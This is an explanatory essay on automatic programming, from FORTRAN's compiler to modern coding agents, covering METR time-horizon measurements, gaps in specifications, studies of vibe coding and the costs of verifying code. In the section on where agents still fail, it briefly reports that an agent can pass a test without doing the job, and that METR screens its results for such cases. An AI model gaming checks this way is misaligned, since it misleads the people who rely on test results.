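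Assigning registers was harder. Programs used index registers to keep their place in long lists of numbers, and the 704 had only three. The early stages of the compiler ignored this limit and produced a program for an imaginary machine with as many index registers as the program needed. A later stage simulated the program, choosing branches at random, to estimate which parts would run most often. The compiler then assigned the three real registers so that most of the loading and storing happened in parts that seldom ran. Backus remembered that the results often astonished the group, because the compiler made efficient changes that they, as programmers, would not have thought of.

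Programmers could leave these choices to a machine because none was meant to change the answer, but they still had to make the ones that did. IBM's *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957) explained to beginners that they could not give the 704 a quadratic equation and direct it to find the roots. They had to know the formula, pick the root they wanted and put the statements in the right order, since a statement computing ROOT at the top of the program would use whatever numbers happened to be in memory. They also had to decide what should happen if the coefficient A was zero. IBM warned that the machine had "no ability to understand what was meant", and a single missing decimal point could prevent a correct translation.

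### The changing meaning of "automatic programming"

IBM's programmers called FORTRAN an automatic programming system, but the phrase already had several meanings. Backus recalled that in 1954 many people used it for systems that let them write short letter codes instead of numerical ones. Others meant software that fetched standard routines from a library and filled in the addresses of the data.

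Rich and Waters (1992) called automatic programming "a moving target" in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*. They observed that nobody still described a compiler as automatic programming, although FORTRAN was arguably a greater step forward than anything since. Once a machine could reliably do part of the work, people used the word "programming" only for the rest. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether automatic programming arrived with FORTRAN in 1957 or never arrived.

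Rich and Waters also wrote that people at cocktail parties imagined an untrained user writing a brief request on any subject and a system that knew only about programming doing the rest without help. They thought no system of their time could serve untrained users, cover every subject and work without human assistance at the same time, so researchers gave up one of these aims. Designers of more powerful languages gave up serving untrained users. Those who built program generators for a single field, such as business data processing, gave up covering every subject, and those who built tools to assist programmers gave up full automation.

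The obstacle was knowledge of the subject. A listener can understand a short request only by filling in what it leaves out, so a general system would have to be an expert on everything, and Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that AI was anywhere near this. That judgement no longer holds, because large language models are trained on text about accounting, shopkeeping and most other subjects people write about. A coding agent can therefore make sensible guesses about a stock program from a request in ordinary English.

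### Searching for a program

Before language models, researchers tried another way to avoid writing instructions, called program synthesis. A person describes what counts as a correct result, and the machine searches for a program that produces it.

One form of description is a set of examples. Rich and Waters gave six for a small function that reads text:

- "132", "42" and "56" should produce 90, 34 and 46.
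- "-17", "2.6" and "380" should all produce −1.

The function reads octal numbers, which count in eights, so 132 means 1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2, or 90. It returns −1 for text that is not a valid octal number, such as 380, because octal has no digit 8. A person who saw only the examples might take a long time to work this out. The examples also fit countless wrong programs, including one that just stores the six answers. Adding examples rules out more of these programs, but eventually writing the examples takes more work than stating the rule.

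A description in formal logic can be exact. The machine tries to prove that a suitable output exists for every valid input. The proof has to show how to construct that output, so the machine can turn it into a program. This approach struggled because many rules of inference can apply at each step of a proof, which makes the search for one very large.

The same growth appears if a machine tries every program. If each instruction can be any of 20, there are 20ⁿ programs with n instructions. A computer that tests a billion programs a second would need the following times to test them all.

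| Instructions | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 10 trillion | almost 3 hours |
| 15 | 33 billion billion | about 1,000 years |
| 20 | 100 million billion billion | about 3.3 billion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a thousand times faster than this one could test every program only about two instructions longer in the same time. Discarding bad candidates early helps more, but even if the machine could rule out half of the options at every step, searching for a 20-instruction program would still take about 3,000 years. By comparison, the FORTRAN job that took four hours to write came to about 1,000 instructions.

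Rich and Waters concluded that no existing method of automated proof could produce programs of realistic size. Even a successful search could return a hopelessly slow program, because nothing built into it favoured efficient ones. Researchers could make the search manageable by restricting it to a narrow class of programs, but the result was another specialised program generator.

### A coding agent's loop

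A language model does not have to try every possibility, because it begins with the sort of program that a person might write. In its first stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it in enormous amounts of text, including code that people have written. If a program has just opened a file of products, the model gives nearly all the probability to a few next steps.

Code that a model predicts as likely can still be wrong, and small risks add up. If the model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each line right, and every line has to be right, the chance that a program of n lines works is 0.99ⁿ. That is 82 per cent for 20 lines, 13 per cent for 200 and about two in a billion for 2,000. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since many different programs would do the job and mistakes tend to cluster. But it shows why writing a long program in a single attempt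 is much harder than testing and repairing it along the way.

Coding agents do the second. A program around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools to search files, edit them and run commands. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to stop her program from reordering Christmas cards in January.

1. The scaffold sends her request to the model, which asks to search the code for the place where the program makes orders. The scaffold returns the relevant files.
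2. The model proposes a change that skips seasonal products outside their season.
3. The scaffold makes the change and runs the program's tests.
4. A test fails because the product list stores dates as text, such as "01/12", which the new code cannot compare with today's date. The scaffold passes the error message to the model.
5. The model proposes a line that converts the text to a date, and the scaffold runs the tests again. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or tokens.

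Errors that stop the program are easy to find this way. But if the agent reads "01/12" as 12 January when the owner meant 1 December, and writes its own test on the same assumption, the test will pass.

People worked in much the same way in the 1950s. The programmer with 47 statements ran the job, saw that the output was wrong, traced the fault to one statement, rewrote it and compiled the program again. Ryckman recalled that a session on the 704 rarely took less than 10 or 15 minutes, so General Motors booked the machine in 15-minute blocks. A coding agent can repeat these steps many times in 15 minutes without a person at the keyboard.

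Training on test results made the models much better at this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a computer checks each result, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can run the tests cheaply, without waiting for a person to judge every attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and notes that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

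### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

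To find the human times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

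where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed four times out of five on 10-hour tasks.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
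| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one working week |

The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the value for GPT-6 Astra and reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR changed its task set between the earlier measurements and this one, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

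Even people close to the measurements expected slower progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

The exact values are uncertain, especially for long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. It later warned that results above 16 hours on this set were unreliable. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

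The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

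Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily after that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

In the first section's invented example, writing the stock program took 35 hours. That is now just inside the horizon of the best models, so an agent might manage it about half the time. Running the agent again after a failure may help only a little. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises the overall success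 rate from 50 to 58 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if every attempt at every task had an even chance. No number of attempts takes it above 67 per cent.

### Experienced developers on their own code

METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start without prior context, as a new employee or contractor would. People who have worked on a program for years can be much faster, and in early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helped them.

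Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Most of them used an AI code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so AI slowed experts down on code they knew well even with a model that could complete 50-minute tasks in half of its attempts.

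These results are compatible. The developers already knew where each change belonged, while the AI had to work that out from the files. The developers also spent time writing requests, waiting for answers and correcting code that was nearly right. The trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them.

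In METR's February 2026 follow-up, the estimate changed direction. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved, because many developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks rather than risk having to work without AI. Developers in both trials also used much weaker models than those of late 2026.

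### A compiler written by agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, with little supervision, on a compiler for the programming language C. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed about 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard test suites Carlini tried.

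No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a job by writing a file in a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, but compiling Linux was one huge job, and the agents all ran into the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini worked around this by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler only the rest. The selection changed each time, so that each agent could look for faults in a different place.

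The finished compiler had serious defects:

- Its programs ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- It could not produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on an ordinary PC, and used GCC for that part.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still faulty.
- Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before.

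Backus's group, who feared that customers would reject programs running at half the speed of handwritten ones, would not have released it.

The $20,000 price looks remarkable beside FORTRAN's 18 person-years partly because the agents had a much easier starting point. Backus's group had to invent many of their methods, while the agents had been trained on decades of published work on compilers and had an exact definition of C, thousands of ready-made tests and a working compiler to check against. The price also leaves out the time Carlini spent designing the tests and working out how the agents would work together.

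### Where writing still fails

Few new programs come with this much help. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, success rates dropped substantially. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, which are more like ordinary jobs than METR's usual tasks are. Part of the gap depends on whether the people who maintain a program would accept the code, but part arises because an agent can pass a test without doing the job, much as a list of six answers passes for a program that reads octal numbers. METR searches its results for such cases, and several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a score.

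For some work, nobody has a test. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of the designs useful. An evaluation is largely software, and the best models can complete a week's worth of programming when somebody else has defined the task, but here they had to decide for themselves what was worth measuring.

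## Saying what the machine should do, and whether that takes an expert

Ordinary requests for software also leave a lot undecided. Suppose the shop owner starts selling online and tells a coding agent, "Let customers cancel an order." Any shopper would understand the request, but writing the program requires at least ten further decisions.

### Ten decisions in five words

| Question | Two reasonable answers | Who can settle it |
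|---|---|---|
| Who may cancel? | The account holder, or anyone with the order number | The owner, with advice on security |
| Until when? | Until someone packs the order, or until it arrives | The owner, within the law |
| Can a customer cancel one item out of five? | Yes, or only the whole order | The owner |
| Does the refund include the delivery charge? | Yes, or only the price of the goods | The owner, within the law |
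| What if the item was part of a three-for-two offer? | Work out the price again without the offer, or refund a third | The owner |
| Where does the money go if the card has expired? | To a bank account, or into store credit | The owner and the payment company |
| Do the goods go back into stock immediately? | Yes, or after someone has checked the shelf | Whoever runs the stockroom |
| What about a cake with a name on it? | No refund once baking starts, or a full refund | The owner |
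| What if the packer seals the parcel just as the customer clicks? | The parcel goes out, or someone opens it again | The owner, once someone points it out |
| What happens to the record of the order? | Delete it, or keep it and mark it as cancelled | The accountant |

The specification must also cover what should never happen. Two clicks on the button must not produce two refunds, and one customer must not be able to cancel another's order.

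Most of these questions are about how this shop treats its customers, and none is about a programming language. The owner could answer them if somebody asked. But if she has always handled cancellations by telephone, she may never have thought about a customer clicking "cancel" while someone is sealing the parcel. An experienced programmer would look for that case out of habit.

### How much a short request can settle

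If each question had only two possible answers, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different programs that let customers cancel an order, and the owner's sentence would fit all of them. To single out the one she wants, she has to answer all ten questions, except those whose answers the agent can work out or she does not care about. More generally, a message containing b yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2ᵇ programs. This is a limit on communication, so it applies however intelligent the machine is, and a more capable machine can only make better guesses about the answers it isn't given.

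Good guesses can help a lot. Suppose an agent that knows how shops usually work has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each answer correctly. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the owner would accept any answer to six of the ten, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the agent had a 98 per cent chance on each question, it would get all ten right about 82 per cent of the time.

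The agent might find some of the missing answers in the shop's terms and conditions, or infer them from last year's refunds. But if only the owner knows an answer, or she has not decided yet, it has to come from her.

Real programs leave far more than ten decisions open. For *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced detailed requirements for 480 existing open-source programs, then cut them down to requests like those a product manager might send. The full requirements averaged 6,764 tokens and the short requests 276, about 4% as many. An agent could predict much of the missing text, so the short requests lose less information than their length suggests.

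The information in a request seems to matter more than how technical it sounds. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) describes earlier research by Lucchetti and colleagues on novice programmers' requests to language models. In that research, the information in a request predicted success better than its technical vocabulary did, and rewording a request without adding information rarely helped.

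### Filling the gaps from common practice

Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no programming background, wanted an application for managing school trips. She wrote a long, detailed request in Romanian, and Google AI Studio, which builds applications from descriptions, produced one in about seven minutes. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes what the tool got right and wrong.

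Some of the model's guesses improved on the request. It filled the database with real Romanian counties, towns and attractions as sample data, and added a column showing which families still owed money.

Other guesses failed. Few teachers would think to mention that a class can go on trips only while it exists. The request didn't mention it, so the application accepted trips in 2030 and in the year 1. It also let the same class book the same attraction twice on the same day. The request did limit pupils' dates of birth, but the application enforced those limits only in its calendar, not when someone typed a date by hand.

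Testing took more than 24 hours of work. Christian Mancas, the other author and a database specialist, built a version by hand in about four hours, but the paper gives no testing time for that version. Mancas had also added four technical requirements to the request and tested the database design himself, so this case does not establish the paper's conclusion that people without programming skills can get the applications they need without expert help.

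In an experiment at ETH Zurich, Thorgeirsson and colleagues asked 100 students to copy or extend three small applications by describing them to a model, without seeing any code. Two had familiar purposes, such as planning meals. The third was a toy with deliberately uninformative labels, so students could not write "a meal planner" and leave the model to fill in the rest from common knowledge. They scored an average of 34 per cent on the toy, compared with 46 and 55 per cent on the familiar applications. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the uninformative labels may not explain the whole gap.

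### What Brooks thought tools could not remove

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the American computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that better tools would leave most of this work untouched, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as awkward languages and slow machines. Essential difficulties belong to the software itself, and Brooks located them in the "specification, design, and testing" of a structure of interlocking data, rules and algorithms.

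Brooks's main argument is a case of Amdahl's law. Removing the accidental difficulties of programming, meaning those not inherent in the software itself, makes the work ten times as fast only if they take up at least nine-tenths of the time. Brooks believed that the conceptual work already took most of the time, and he saw no single development that promised a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

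The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to tools that help people express a design they have already worked out. Coding agents also do some of the design work that Brooks considered essential, such as choosing how to store a cancelled order or making sure that two clicks cannot produce two refunds. Brooks knew program generators only for narrow fields such as sorting, and his doubts about AI have held up no better than those of Rich and Waters.

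Brooks's account of clients has lasted better. He wrote that "the clients do not know what they want", that they usually do not know which questions need answers, and that they cannot specify a modern product correctly before trying some versions of it. An agent that wrote flawless code would still face this problem.

Brooks also proposed a remedy, which was to build quick prototypes for the client to react to. The developer of the grading application did this with her report for students. The shop owner could likewise try a cancel button and notice that it offers to cancel a parcel already on the van. But the method helps only when trying the program reveals what is wrong.

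### Dijkstra's case against plain language

In a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Edsger Dijkstra objected to giving machines instructions in ordinary language. He disputed its supporters' assumption that the person would have less to do if the machine did more, because communication takes work of its own and a badly chosen language can increase the work for both the person and the machine.

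Dijkstra regarded using formal symbols as a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took genius. In his view, people find their native language natural because it lets them easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

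A shop might tell its customers, "You can cancel any order within 14 days. We cannot cancel orders after dispatch." These rules contradict each other if an order leaves on the second day and the customer cancels on the fifth. The program has to accept or refuse that cancellation, so whoever writes the code must decide which rule takes priority.

A coding agent also makes this choice in a formal language, but the owner does not read the code and may never find out what the agent chose. Dijkstra, discussing languages that imitate mathematics and plain English, warned that someone who understands the problem but not programming will probably be satisfied "if he recognizes the problem".

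Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to use as to make. He was too pessimistic, since many people now get working programs this way. But he also warned that these languages make it easy to write nonsense without noticing, and that is still true. An agent can reduce the risk by asking about a specific case, such as asking a shop owner whether the shop should refund a customer who cancels on Friday when the parcel left on Tuesday. The owner can answer without knowing any formal logic.

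### English-like languages, menus and spreadsheets

COBOL's designers had more faith in English. Gorelik reports that they wanted the language to use as much of it as possible and to suit inexperienced programmers, even if this made it less powerful. A COBOL program for the shop might contain this line:

`IF STAGE = "PAID" MOVE PRICE TO REFUND. MOVE "CANCELLED" TO STAGE.`

In the original language, the full stop after REFUND ends the rule, so the program marks every order it reaches as cancelled, including those already on the van. A manager could easily miss this and read the whole line as a rule about orders that are paid for but not yet sent. Shneiderman reported in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985) that even programmers often missed these full stops. He observed that a program's meaning is at least as hard to master as its syntax.

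Fourth-generation languages took another approach, which James Martin promoted in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981). With many of them, the user describes a result, such as a list of unpaid orders sorted by date, and the software works out the steps. Also in 1981, a small British company released The Last One, which offered the user menus and then wrote a program in BASIC. Its creator explained the name by saying that people would never need to write another program.

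According to Gorelik, this wave produced report builders and SQL, a language for querying databases, and both let people do more without a programmer. They work well when a request takes a form their designers foresaw, but the designers would probably not have included an option for the owner's rule about cakes.

Spreadsheets went much further. Brooks noted that people routinely used them for jobs that would once have required a custom COBOL program. He thought the most powerful productivity strategy for many organisations was to give office workers computers with good general software and "turn them loose".

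Spreadsheets succeeded with a formal notation, such as `=B2*C2`, rather than an imitation of English. One reason is that a shopkeeper who types a formula immediately sees the answer for her own figures and can often tell when it is badly wrong. She is also writing the program for herself, so she does not have to explain her business to anyone else.

Knowing the business does not prevent mistakes, however. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998), Raymond Panko collected audits and experiments and found errors in 1 per cent or more of formula cells, even in carefully made spreadsheets. Auditors found at least one error in most of the working spreadsheets they examined. The risk adds up across formulas as it does across lines of code. At 1 per cent per formula, a sheet with 300 formulas has a 95 per cent chance of containing a mistake. Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a total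 that leaves out the last row can still look plausible.

### Whether agents can find out by asking

A human contractor can fill the gaps in a request by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can do the same. Its 100 tasks were based on freelance jobs from the website Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and questioned another model, which played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then wrote the software without further help, and succeeded only if the program passed every acceptance test.

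GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 per cent of the tasks. Li and colleagues also tested two weaker models with different amounts of information.

| Model | Passed without asking | Passed after asking | Passed with full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 43 percentage points of the 69-point gap between Luna's lowest and highest scores. Luna still failed 51 tasks after asking, about twice as many as the 25 it failed with full requirements, so roughly half of those 51 failures came from information it had not obtained or had not used properly.

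The 6 per cent figure probably exaggerates the harm of not asking. The tests required particular input and output formats, which the agents learned partly from the client, whereas a real customer might accept others. But the experiment also made asking unusually easy. Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify important details, and the simulated client had complete requirements to answer from, unlike the clients Brooks described. In the original Upwork conversations, about 31 per cent of the requirements that clients left out of their first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange.

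An agent also has to use the answers it gets. Peng and colleagues let older models ask up to 16 questions about each short request. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74 per cent of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 70 per cent, yet Opus passed slightly more of the tests, 38 per cent against 37. On a smaller set of tasks, Peng and colleagues gave six models every hidden answer in advance, as a list of questions and replies. Four of the six did worse with this list than with the complete requirements in one organised document.

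Agents in both experiments knew they could ask questions, so the results do not show whether an agent would stop to ask the shop owner about delivery charges if she had typed her five words and gone to serve a customer.

### What people build without training

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by describing it to a model and judging the result by running it, without reading the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work roughly like this. A third had no training in programming, a third were novices and a third professionals.

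Among those with no training, 59 per cent had made creative or hobby projects, 52 per cent small scripts and almost a third web or mobile applications. Only 17 per cent had made software for real use at work, half the share among professionals.

All three groups gave similar ratings to the quality of AI-written code, and were about equally likely to say that it could look correct while hiding deeper problems. But people without training were more likely than professionals to ask the model to try again instead of debugging the code, and to give up because they could not understand it. About 45 per cent of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who said they never did had no training. These are self-reports, so they do not show whose programs worked better.

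Students also trust themselves more to give instructions than to check the result. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had directed agents to build applications for a course. Sixty-one per cent thought they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, but only 36 per cent thought they could judge whether the code was correct.

In the ETH Zurich experiment, which measured success directly, students' success at building the applications correlated with their scores on a computer science test (r = 0.39) and their marks for a written explanation of a technical idea (r = 0.29). Together, the two scores accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in students' success, so most of it had other sources. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues allowed for general reasoning ability, the computer science score still predicted success, but the correlation with writing was no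 longer statistically significant.

The students could not see or edit any code, so knowledge of computer science must have helped in some other way, perhaps by helping them notice separate cases and describe each one. But they had all taken an introductory course and used a model from May 2025, so the experiment does not show how complete beginners would do with current agents.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues also describe a more direct comparison from 2025, in which people with and without programming experience explained small data problems to a language model and to another person. The programmers did modestly better, but how people explained the problems, such as whether they gave plenty of examples, mattered more than programming experience.

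Some stronger claims about expertise rest on studies of experts alone, which can show how experts use their knowledge but not how far other people would get without it. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed videos of experienced coders and concluded that expertise was essential, but acknowledged that they had not studied anyone without it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) judged that people outside the profession would probably struggle to build complex software with the tools available that year.

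Security flaws are a particular danger for beginners, because a program that shows private data to strangers can work perfectly for its owner, who is then unlikely to find the fault by using it. Someone who asks for a program that lets customers see their orders has not said who must not see them. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported a scan of 1,645 applications that people had built with Lovable, a service for making software from descriptions. In 170 of them, anyone could read information about the users. Employees of Replit, a competitor, carried out the scan, which covered only one service at one time.

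### Knowledge of programming and knowledge of the job

The teacher in Bucharest could state that a class has between 10 and 27 pupils and that a pupil belongs to only one class in a year. She knew this from her job and didn't need programming to know it. But it takes knowledge of programming to realize that people will type dates by hand as well as pick them from a calendar, and that a program should check both.

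Agents have made it almost unnecessary to know how to write in a programming language. It still helps to look for awkward cases and to be able to judge whether the finished program handles them. Professionals' habits in the survey and the ETH Zurich results both suggest this, though neither shows that a beginner needs these skills. None of these studies gave complete beginners and professionals the same job with the agents of late 2026.

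The evidence that somebody must supply knowledge of the job is stronger. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate rose by 69 percentage points when it received the full requirements, although its programming ability had not changed. The best and worst of the nine models differed by only 28 points after asking their questions. Part of the 69-point gain came from learning the required formats, and the rest came from learning what a particular client wanted.

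If an agent asked the ten questions, an owner who has handled cancellations for years could probably answer most of them in an afternoon. A programmer who has never run a shop might think of more questions but could not answer them for her. If the agent guesses instead of asking, how much she needs the programmer depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. She can put up with a badly sorted list of orders, but not with a page that shows strangers her customers' addresses.

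## Checking the program and keeping it working

The shop owner can test whether her order page shows customers' addresses to strangers. She opens two accounts, places an order from one and tries to view it from the other. If she gets an error message, the page has passed this test, but it may still show the address to someone who changes the order number in the URL or who hasn't logged in.

### Testing, review and proof

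Programmers have three main ways to gain confidence in a program. Testing means running it on chosen cases and comparing the results with the right answers. In expert review, a programmer reads the code to look for mistakes. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that the program meets its specification.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A way to run the program and a known right answer for each case | Any case that nobody tried |
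| Expert review | A reader who understands the code and its purpose, and has enough time | Faults that look like correct code, especially in long changes |
| Formal verification | An exact specification and a mathematical model of the language or machine | Anything the specification leaves out or the model gets wrong |

Even a tiny program can have more cases than anyone can test. Suppose a refund routine takes two 32-bit numbers, the amount a customer paid and the amount she wants back. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

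Testers therefore try a sample. If a fraction p of all cases would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so if 3,000 tests all pass, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one case in 1,000 would fail. The figure holds only if the tests resemble the cases the program will handle in use. Programmers usually pick awkward cases instead, which finds more faults but doesn't allow this calculation. Dijkstra argued in *The Humble Programmer* that testing is good at revealing bugs but hopeless at showing that none are left.

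A reviewer can notice a case that nobody thought to test, but reading code is slow. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) examined 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco and advised reviewers to read at most 400 lines at a time and no more than about 500 an hour. At 400 lines an hour, the 100,000-line compiler that Carlini's agents wrote would take 250 hours to read. A reviewer charging $100 an hour would cost $25,000, more than the agents did.

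Careful reviewers of code also miss faults. In 2012 OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, gained a feature that let one computer send another a short message and get it back. The sender also stated the message's length, and the code never compared that figure with the real length. Anyone could send one byte, say it was 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. An expert had reviewed the change before it was added, but the fault, later known as Heartbleed, remained for two years.

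### Why no checker works for every program

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it is correct. The same is true of any other property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do and not how their code looks.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which grew out of Turing's 1936 paper. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

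Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever sends an order for more than £1,000. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P with its orders blocked and then, if P finishes, sends an order for £2,000. The new program sends a large order if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove particular programs correct. Suppose the refund routine gives the customer what she asks for if that is no more than she paid, and otherwise gives her what she paid. In both cases the refund is no larger than the payment, so two lines of reasoning cover all 18 billion billion pairs.

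A useful checker can also answer "don't know" when it can't decide whether a program is correct. An agent that writes both a program and its proof can write the program in a form that makes the proof easier. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't show how much it costs to verify the programs people want.

### The cost of an accepted result

Whichever method people use, they have to check the bad results as well as the good ones. If each attempt has the same chance of acceptance, the expected cost is

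cost of an accepted result = (run cost + review cost) / acceptance rate

because an agent with a one-in-two chance needs two attempts on average. With a $5 run, a $50 review and half of the results accepted, each accepted result costs $110, of which $100 is review. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of an accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $110 |
| Runs become free | $100 |
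| Review costs $25 | $60 |
| Reviewers accept 90 per cent | $61 |
| A free automatic test removes four-fifths of the bad results before review | $70 |

The formula leaves out the effect of a reviewer's comments, which may help the next attempt succeed. It also leaves out tasks that are beyond a given agent, where more attempts only raise the cost, and accepted results that turn out to be wrong. If one in 50 accepted results hides a fault that later costs $5,000 to fix, that adds an average of $100 to the cost of each, nearly doubling the original figure.

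### How much of the agents' work is good enough

Test results are a poor guide to whether a project would accept a change. METR (2026) studied changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to criticism, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only a small correction.

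The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around maintainers' judgement. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code, and the open question is whether the code is good. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the graders use tests the agent has not seen and a maintainer's list of criteria, such as following the project's conventions and not breaking what already works.

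Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version released in October. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a fault in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same fault, and the agent should find and repair both.

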